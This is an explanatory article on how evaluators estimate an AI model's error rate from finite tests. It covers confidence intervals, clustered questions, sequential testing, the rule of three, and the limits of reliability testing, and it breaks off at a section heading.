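# How evaluators can know a model's error rate, and the limits of testing

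## What an error rate is and what separates a test result from it

The error rate of an AI model is the probability that its output is wrong on an input from a stated population of inputs. People who build, buy or regulate models want to know the error rate before they rely on them, but they cannot observe it directly because nobody has yet typed most of the inputs that matter. An evaluator can instead run the model on a finite collection of inputs, the test set, and count the failures. A grader, which may be an answer key, a person, a program or a second AI model, decides which outputs are failures. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the test set is often a benchmark, a standard collection of questions on which many developers report a score. Estimating the error rate from that score requires an inference about inputs outside the test.

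### What a claim about an error rate has to fix

A claim such as "this model is wrong 9% of the time" has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies the model and its settings, the inputs, and the rule for what counts as wrong. The inputs and how often each one occurs make up the target population.

The settings behind a test result include more than the choice of model. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) studied public rankings of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Each row in such a ranking describes a configuration made up of the base model and its prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget. The scoring method also affects the results. On tau2-bench, one benchmark in the study, scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 points when a task counted as solved if any one of four attempts succeeded. On AgentRewardBench,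 Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts judged the agents, but GPT-4o ranked first when the judge was another model, GPT-4o-mini.

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above some search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that offers tools for building custom AI models, to test them. Oumi put the questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. According to the Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), 15% of the overviews were wrong in October and 9% in February. Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported each claim in the overviews it could assess, and by that standard the results were far worse.

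For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a team at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. The university's summary (WashU, 2026) reports that about 11% of the 98,020 checkable claims in the overviews lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. This benchmark tests models without search, using a corrected set of 1,000 questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues selected from the original SimpleQA (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025).

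| Share "wrong" | System | Inputs | What counts as wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of overviews | AI Overviews, Gemini 3 | SimpleQA | The overview lacks the correct answer | Oumi |
| 61% of overviews | AI Overviews, Gemini 3 | SimpleQA | The answer is wrong, or the cited sources fail to support some claim | Oumi |
| 33% of claims | AI Overviews, Gemini 3 | SimpleQA | The cited sources do not support the claim | Oumi |
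| 11% of claims | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Trending searches | The cited pages do not support the claim, or contradict it | WashU |
| 28% of answers | Gemini 3 Pro, no search | SimpleQA Verified | The answer does not get the grade "correct" | Google DeepMind |

The top three rows describe the same overviews, so the difference between 9% and 61% comes entirely from the rule for counting errors. Search probably explains most of the gap between 9% and 28%, because Oumi notes that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two question sets. But the 28% may also include questions the model declined to answer. SimpleQA's grading scheme marks these "not attempted", and they lower accuracy even though the model said nothing false.

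The gap between 33% and 11% of claims may reflect different checking methods as well as easier questions. Oumi compared each claim with the text fragments that the overview linked to, while the Washington University team used the cited webpages. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could fail Oumi's check and pass the other.

Google's spokesman objected that Oumi's study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". This is a fair complaint about the target population. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, describes questions designed to challenge the leading models of the time. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of the 4,326 questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Few people search for things like that. The error rate on everyday searches therefore remains unknown, and the objection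 doesn't show that it is low.

The same article shows how easy it is to apply a rate measured on one population to another. It applies Oumi's result to the more than 5 trillion searches that Google handles in a year, and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate assumes every search produces an overview. The Washington University team saw one on 13.7% of its queries, which would reduce the figure to roughly 7 million an hour. Even this is shaky, because the error rate comes from trivia questions and the frequency of overviews from trending topics. Overviews were also much more common for queries phrased as questions, appearing on nearly 65% of them and 9.5% of the rest.

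### The error rate p, and three claims that people run together

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, describe a test as a chain: an input comes up at random from a population, the model produces an output, and a judge returns a verdict. Write p for the probability that the output at the end of such a chain really is wrong under the chosen rule, whatever an actual grader makes of it. For a population with a list of possible inputs x,

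p = Σ w(x) · e(x)

where w(x) is the share of the population that input x makes up, e(x) is the chance that the model gets x wrong, and the sum runs over all inputs. The chance e(x) need not be 0 or 1. Google's system can answer a query correctly and then, seconds later, answer the same query incorrectly.

Suppose that p is 2% and the model answers a million questions from the population. About 20,000 of the answers will be wrong. This is an average-case claim, which gives the share of inputs on which the model errs but not how the errors are distributed. Suppose also that 10,000 of the questions are about drug doses and the model gets half of them wrong. Those 5,000 errors leave 15,000 among the other 990,000 questions, an error rate of about 1.5%. The average is still 2%, but a nurse who uses the model only for doses faces an error rate of 50%.

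Estimating the error rate within a subgroup therefore requires evidence from that subgroup, and a general test provides little of it. Of 1,000 questions drawn at random from this population, about ten would concern doses. Wu and colleagues frame the problem as estimating a "risk profile", a separate error rate for each environment in which people will use the model.

Correctness on every input is a still stronger, worst-case claim. When people say that a pocket calculator can add, they mean that it gets every sum within its range right, so one wrong sum would refute them. Wu and colleagues use addition as an example, treating each pair of numbers as a separate task, so that good results on other pairs cannot make up for a failure on one. A random sample can estimate the average quite well without establishing such a claim, because all of a model's errors can be in a small set of inputs that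 the evaluator never tries. Wu and colleagues formalize this possibility in a theorem. "98% accurate" is evidence about the average, and readers who take it to mean that the model gets doses right, or that it can add, are unknowingly making a different claim.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even an average can refer to two things. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

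Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question. If it answers 980 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly in a single run, and the grader is reliable, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 98%. If the model's answers vary between runs, the evaluator can estimate its benchmark accuracy as precisely as needed by asking every question many times. In both cases, its generalized accuracy remains uncertain. The model might have scored 97% or 99% on another 1,000 questions of the same kind, and the evaluator can't find out by rerunning the original ones.

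For this reason, the margin of uncertainty is wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026). Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is too little evidence to tell which is better on questions of that kind in general. Evaluators who report one accuracy figure with one margin often don't make clear which kind of accuracy they mean. The textbook margin, calculated from the spread of results across questions, suits generalized accuracy but is wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

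NIST's analysis also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. These averages don't show that the models' results varied less from run to run on the tables than on the arguments, but more from question to question. An evaluator with time for more testing would do better to write new table questions than to rerun the old ones, while the case for rerunning is stronger with the arguments.

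Generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions similar to the benchmark's, so it equals 1 − p only if those questions are the target population, with the same frequencies. They can differ greatly, as in SimpleQA Verified. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and in a last step they cut the set from 1,073 to 1,000 by discarding questions that all the leading models solved. This was reasonable, because a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to measure progress. But questions similar to these 1,000 are ones that were hard for models in 2025, so an accuracy of 72.1% on them is not an estimate of Gemini's accuracy on the questions people bring to it. In comments on another NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University point to a growing number of field reports in which AI agents do worse in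 use than on benchmarks.

### A test of 1,000 questions

Suppose a company plans to put a question-answering model into service and expects a million questions. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from the log of a pilot and runs the model once on each, with the settings the company will use. The grader marks 20 answers wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, so the simplest projection is 20,000 wrong answers in the million. If the grader had marked none wrong, the same calculation would project zero wrong answers, which nobody should believe, so that result would need a separate interpretation.

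Evaluators usually report a figure like the 2% with a confidence interval, a range around it that allows for chance in which questions were drawn. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times, with 1,000 fresh questions each time, and used the same 95% method to calculate a range from each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain p. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many tests, but people often misread it as the probability that p lies in the one range the evaluator actually has. For 20 failures in 1,000, the usual methods give a range from a little over 1% to about 3%, or between 12,000 and 31,000 wrong answers in the million.

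That range takes the rest of the test on trust. The observed 2% can differ from the true rate in five ways, and the interval allows for chance alone:

- Chance decides which 1,000 questions the evaluator happens to draw. A second draw from the same log might produce 14 failures, or 27, with the model unchanged.
- The grader makes mistakes. A wrong date in the answer key turns a correct answer into a failure, and a lenient judge model lets a wrong answer through.
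- Some kinds of input never reach the test. If the pilot ran only in English and the service also opens in Portuguese, the 1,000 questions hold no direct evidence about the Portuguese ones.
- The test may have no means of showing a failure, even when the right question is in it. Oumi's check for correctness covered only the answer to the question asked, so a false statement beside a right answer left no mark on the 9%.
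- Conditions can change between the test and use: the developer updates the model, users start to ask other things, or the model has met the test questions in its training and does better on them than it will on new ones. The risk from training data led NIST to keep the test data in a program it announced in July 2026 away from developers, according to PYMNTS, in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

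## Estimating an error rate from a finite sample

Chance in which questions are drawn is the easiest source of error to handle, because probability theory gives its likely size. Many evaluators still leave it out. According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the dominant practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the model with the higher figure better. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam-style questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were small enough to be due to chance.

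### The standard error of a proportion

Score an answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a question drawn at random the score is 1 with probability p, so its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of failures in n questions has variance np(1 − p). The observed error rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and p:

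SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The evaluator doesn't know p, so substitutes the observed rate, p̂. With 20 failures in 1,000, SE = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the center. The 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is therefore 2% plus or minus 0.87 points, or about 1.1% to 2.9%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for language models.

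The margin of error hardly depends on the size of the population. A service expecting a billion questions would get practically the same interval as one expecting a million. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test questions, so halving it takes four times as many. At an error rate of 2%, the margin is 0.87 points with 1,000 questions, 0.43 with 4,000 and 0.09 with 100,000. When errors are rare, the number of failures is a better guide to precision than the number of questions, because the standard error is close to p̂ divided by the square root of the number of failures. Twenty failures give a standard error of about 22% of the estimated rate, whether they came from 1,000 questions or 10,000.

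Comparing models also takes large tests. In an example with made-up but plausible variances, Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

### Small tests and rates near zero

Suppose the evaluator had tried only 50 questions on a model whose true error rate is 2%. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. In that case p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the simple interval contains only 0%. A nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in more than a third of such tests. If one question fails, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates. Both problems arise because the simple interval assumes a symmetric bell curve, while counts of rare failures are skewed, with most near zero and a few much higher.

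Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over all accuracies, most of which were far from the extremes where the method does worst. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran a similar simulation for programs that sort texts into categories. With a true success rate of 95% and 20 cases, the simple interval contained the true rate only 66% of the time. The basic bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, did badly in both studies.

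Four better methods are in common use.

The Wilson interval keeps every value of p that would make the observed rate unsurprising. It calculates the standard error from each candidate p instead of from p̂, and retains the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic, with z = 1.96, gives

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

To approximate this with the Agresti-Coull interval, the evaluator adds two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes, which here makes 22 failures in 1,004, and then applies the simple formula.

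The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its upper limit is the error rate at which 20 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which 20 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. If the draws are independent, at least 95% of intervals built this way are guaranteed to contain p. The share is usually above 95%, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

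A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value of p was before the test. With a flat prior and k failures in n questions, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for p, and the interval is its middle 95%. Someone who accepts the prior can say that p lies in this interval with 95% probability, a claim that a confidence interval doesn't support.

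| Method | 20 failures in 1,000 | 1 failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (Wald) | 1.1% to 2.9% | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Wilson | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Agresti-Coull | 1.3% to 3.1% | −0.6% to 11.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.5% to 10.4% |

With 1,000 questions, the choice of interval makes little difference, although the simple interval is about 0.2 points too low. With 50 questions, the simple interval's upper limit, which is usually the limit a buyer cares about, is little more than half that of the others.

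Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull, which Bowyer and colleagues did not test, but also considers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable. In Anglin's simulations of independent cases, the Wilson interval contained the true value 89% of the time in its worst case, while Agresti-Coull never fell below 92.5%. An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage has to accept the wider Clopper-Pearson interval.

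The evidence for the Bayesian interval is a little weaker than it looks, because the main simulation drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior. That is the most favorable case possible for the method. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the simple ones. A flat prior also treats an error rate of 50% as being as likely beforehand as one of 2%, which few people would believe of a model about to enter service. This assumption has little effect on the interval after twenty failures, but much more when there are none.

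Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple interval works well with thousands of questions. But they argue that nobody can know in advance how many are enough, because that depends on the unknown error rate, and that the better formulas take no extra effort to use.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas, as they stand, assume that the evaluator drew each question independently. Often this is false. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller handles them by adding a term to the standard error:

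SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score on question i of cluster c, s̄ is the average score, and the sums run over every pair of questions within each cluster. A pair adds to the total if both scores are on the same side of the average and subtracts if they are on opposite sides. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If the model always gets the questions in a cluster all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single observation.

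Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. RACE-H is another reading test, and MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. This is the number of independent questions that would have been equally informative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
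|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

So RACE-H provides more information about a model's average score than DROP does, with barely a third as many questions. This follows from a rule in survey research that clustering multiplies the variance of the average by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of questions per cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in question scores that lies between clusters. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. The ratios also imply a ρ of around 0.5 for DROP and below 0.1 for RACE-H, though these estimates are rough because the clusters differ in size.

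Suppose the evaluator in the running example had drawn about sixty documents from the log and used every question people asked about them, again finding 20 failures in 1,000. If the results cluster as strongly as on DROP, the standard error rises from 0.44 to 1.35 points, and the simple interval runs from −0.6% to 4.6%. To avoid the impossible lower limit, Anglin puts an effective sample size into the Wilson formula. With an effective sample of 1,000/3.05², or about 107 questions, the interval becomes 0.6% to 6.7%. The company should then expect between 6,000 and 67,000 wrong answers in its million, compared with 13,000 to 31,000 when the questions were independent.

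A 95% interval that ignores clusters can contain the true rate far less than 95% of the time. Anglin simulated a classifier with a true success rate of 90%, tested on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a ρ of roughly 0.1. Unadjusted Agresti-Coull intervals contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Adjusting for the effective sample size, with a further correction for the small number of people, brought this close to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues had found that Miller's clustered standard errors also fail in small tests and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative, which Anglin's adjustment now provides.

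A test with very few clusters contains too little information about how clusters differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, showed this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of Miller's correction, raised the 51% only to 85%. Estimating ρ from separate data on 15 other source problems and widening the interval to match raised it to 93%.

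Clusters don't always matter this much. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu found that for a typical system only about 3% of the variance lay between repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. An evaluator can't tell which case applies without results from several clusters. If ρ is high, adding more questions per cluster helps little. On GSM-Symbolic, going from five variants per template to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

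### Repeated answers to the same question

Part of the variance of a score comes from differences between questions in e, the model's chance of a wrong answer, and the rest from the luck of a single answer within a question. If the evaluator collects K answers to each question and averages them, only the second part shrinks:

Variance of the estimate = [ Var(e) + mean of e(1 − e) / K ] / n

Miller works through an example in which answers are either right or wrong and e is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-question part of the variance is then 1/12 and the within-question part is 1/6. Taking K answers per question instead of one multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, so the interval can become at most 42% narrower.

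An even spread implies that the model is wrong half the time, so the factor doesn't apply to a model with an error rate of 2%. For such a model, the gain depends on where the failures fall. Three patterns would each produce about 20 failures in 1,000:

- The model always fails on 2% of questions and never on the rest. All the variance is between questions, and repeating them gains nothing.
- Every question has the same 2% chance of failure. All the variance is within questions, so ten answers to each are as good as 10,000 questions, and the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.14 points.
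- The model fails half the time on 4% of questions and never on the rest. The two parts are almost equal, and unlimited repetition would bring the standard error down to 0.31 points.

An evaluator can't distinguish these patterns from a single run, but can by running the same questions again. In the first pattern, the model fails the same 20 questions again. In the second it probably fails none of them, and in the third it fails about ten. Until the evaluator has checked, it is a mistake to treat 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent results.

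Some evaluators try to remove the luck by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against this. In the even-spread example, a temperature of zero turns every chance of failure into 0 or 1, which triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance that came from luck is now variance between questions, which repeating each question can't reduce. If the company will run the model at a higher temperature, the evaluator has also tested a different system from the one people will use.

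NIST based its analysis on the same split, using generalized linear mixed models. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the use of mixed-effects models in defense testing, where a "random effect" can represent one day's deviation from the overall average. In NIST's analysis, each question's difficulty is a random effect, and each AI model has an ability. Roughly, a correct answer is more likely when the ability is higher and the difficulty is lower. NIST fitted these statistical models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages).

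On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averaging, but with narrower intervals. Plain averaging over several runs per question gave intervals of intermediate width. The analysis also estimated each question's difficulty. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty ratings. This may mean that people and language models struggle with different things, or that the writers' ratings were poor.

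The extra precision depends on more assumptions. An analyst has to specify how difficulty varies across questions, typically with a bell curve, and in the simplest version also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. NIST claims the advantage only when the statistical model is well specified, though it adds that the method offers some ways to check the fit. For an AI model that fails on 20 questions in 1,000, I expect those checks to be weak, because so few failures provide little information about the shape of the difficulty distribution.

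### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 95% interval also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of questions beforehand. Suppose the company requires an error rate below 5%, and the evaluator checks the results every 50 questions and plans to stop once the interval lies below that limit. Each check gives a model that exceeds the limit another chance to pass by luck. For a standard two-sided test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks forever is certain to get a false positive eventually.

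Anytime-valid methods let the evaluator check the results after every answer. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them using the example of a bettor who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

To test the hypothesis that p is at least 5%, the bettor starts with $1. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95, about 1.03, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If p is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1, so the game is fair. If p is higher, the bettor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches $20. Five failures in the first 250 questions would bring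 it to $20.82. If the model's true error rate is 2%, the money reaches $20 after about 250 questions on average.

The freedom to stop makes the test somewhat less precise. An evaluator who had committed to exactly 250 questions could have rejected the hypothesis with six failures, at the same 5% risk of error. With six failures, the bettor has only about $8 and must keep testing.

An evaluator can run one such bet against every possible value of p and keep the values whose bettors have not yet reached $20. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of ranges, one after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most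 informative. Poor predictions widen the ranges but don't invalidate them. In some of the paper's experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random did better than the more elaborate rules.

Zhou and colleagues apply the betting method to a different problem. Practitioners often look for weaknesses by testing just 10 to 50 cases, choosing each in light of the last. Because these cases are deliberately unrepresentative, the results can't be used to estimate the average error rate, but they can be used to test whether performance falls below a threshold in any subgroup that makes up more than a stated share of the population. In the experiments, 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion. Finding a failing subgroup is conclusive, but finding none certifies the model only if the auditor's search would eventually have found such a subgroup if one existed.

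### Benchmark questions that nobody drew at random

Every interval for generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample. Miller states this assumption openly, supposing that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Most benchmarks' questions were not drawn at random. People wrote them, copied them from exams or, as with SimpleQA Verified, kept the ones that leading models got wrong. A critic can reasonably ask what the 95% refers to when there was no random draw to repeat. Adding questions doesn't help, because if the selection favored hard ones, 100,000 of them would give a very narrow interval around an accuracy that is too low.

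An evaluator can respond by reporting only the model's accuracy on the benchmark. This does not require defining a population beyond the benchmark, but it does not tell the buyer how often the model will err on other inputs.

Another approach is to draw the sample at random from a set of questions that already exists. In Hsu and Shekhar's method, the evaluator picks questions from a fixed set with known probabilities, and Qiu defines the target as the score on an existing pool. The company in the running example did the same when it drew 1,000 questions from its pilot log. The 95% confidence level then describes a procedure that somebody carried out and could repeat. But it applies only to the log, and extending it to next year's million questions requires assuming that they will resemble the log.

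Defenders of the usual practice can also treat the imaginary population as a thought experiment about how much the score would have changed if the authors had written other questions of the same kind. NIST asks evaluators who rely on such a statistical model to say so and to disclose its assumptions. Under this interpretation, the standard error is useful mainly as a caution against preferring one model to another because of a difference that could easily come from swapping some questions for similar ones. The uncertainty can be smaller than the standard error, because scores vary less when authors deliberately balance their topics than when questions are drawn at random. When Qiu held the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the target 99% of the time.

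I think the objection rules out reading a benchmark's interval as a range for the error rate in use. It is much weaker against an evaluator who samples from a log of real use, which is a strong reason to collect such a log.

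## What a test with no failures can show

Suppose the grader finds no wrong answers among the company's 1,000 questions. The simple interval then shrinks to the single value 0%, so it doesn't help. The evaluator can instead calculate how high the error rate could be before finding no wrong answers would be surprising.

### The rule of three

If the error rate is p and the questions are independent, the model gets one question right with probability 1 − p and all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which only 5% of tests would be clean:

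(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n test questions, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 correct answers the limit is 0.3%, so the evaluator can't rule out 3,000 wrong answers in a million answers. The rule applies the remaining 5% entirely to the upper limit because the lower limit is zero anyway. The Clopper-Pearson interval splits the 5% equally between the two limits, which gives an upper limit of 0.37%.

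The same equation gives the number of clean tests that a claim requires at 95% confidence:

| Claim: error rate below | Failure-free tests needed | Wrong answers in a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| one in a million | 2,995,731 | 1 |

For the last claim, the company would have to grade about three times as many answers as it expects the service to give.

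A model whose error rate is below the claimed limit will often fail such a test. If its error rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of a clean result, and even at a tenth of the limit the chance is only 74%. A developer also can't simply start again after a failure, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A model with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of answering 2,995 questions without an error. If it takes the test ten times, with patches in between that make no difference, the chance of at least one clean result is 40%.

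A clean result also does little to distinguish good models from very good ones. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the company's test 37% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes about 90% of the time. In service, the first would give about 1,000 wrong answers per million and the second about 100.

### The rule of succession

Like any confidence limit, the 0.3% comes with no probability that p lies below it. That takes a prior, and in the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the case of a flat one. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule weights each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives p the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m answers are all right is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over that density:

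∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 correct answers, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 1,002, and the company should expect about 1,000 wrong answers in its million.

When m = n, the formula gives (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than a half. After a clean test of any length, there is only about an even chance that another test of the same length will also be clean. The chance that the whole million will be clean is about 0.1%.

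These figures depend heavily on the prior, which many analysts choose for mathematical convenience. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when assuming no knowledge of the error rate, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. It cuts the expected number of wrong answers from about 1,000 to about 500 and raises the chance of a second thousand answers with no errors from 50% to 71%.

### One failure in a billion hours

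Engineers encountered this limit in aircraft software long before chatbots needed testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. For software that runs continuously, they show that an observer with no prior beliefs who has seen t hours without failure should give even odds on another t hours without failure. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, that observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

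In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reach a similar conclusion without using a prior. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

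Both papers also examine ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In a program that Butler and Finelli analyze, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers need a long run without failures after the latest fix to be confident that it hasn't.

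Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Engineers would therefore have to measure joint failures directly, and these are as rare as the failures of a single very reliable system.

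Evaluators of language models have the advantage that they can put a year's questions to a chatbot in far less than a year. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and engineers can test ten a second, checking the aircraft requirement takes 1.3 years instead of a million. But a person or program has to decide whether each answer is right, which, as Butler and Finelli note, often takes much longer than producing it. An evaluator may be able to collect three million answers from a question-answering model without being able to judge them all reliably.

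The argument became widely known through self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, with some deaths occurring along the way, would take about five billion miles.

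### Conservative Bayesian inference

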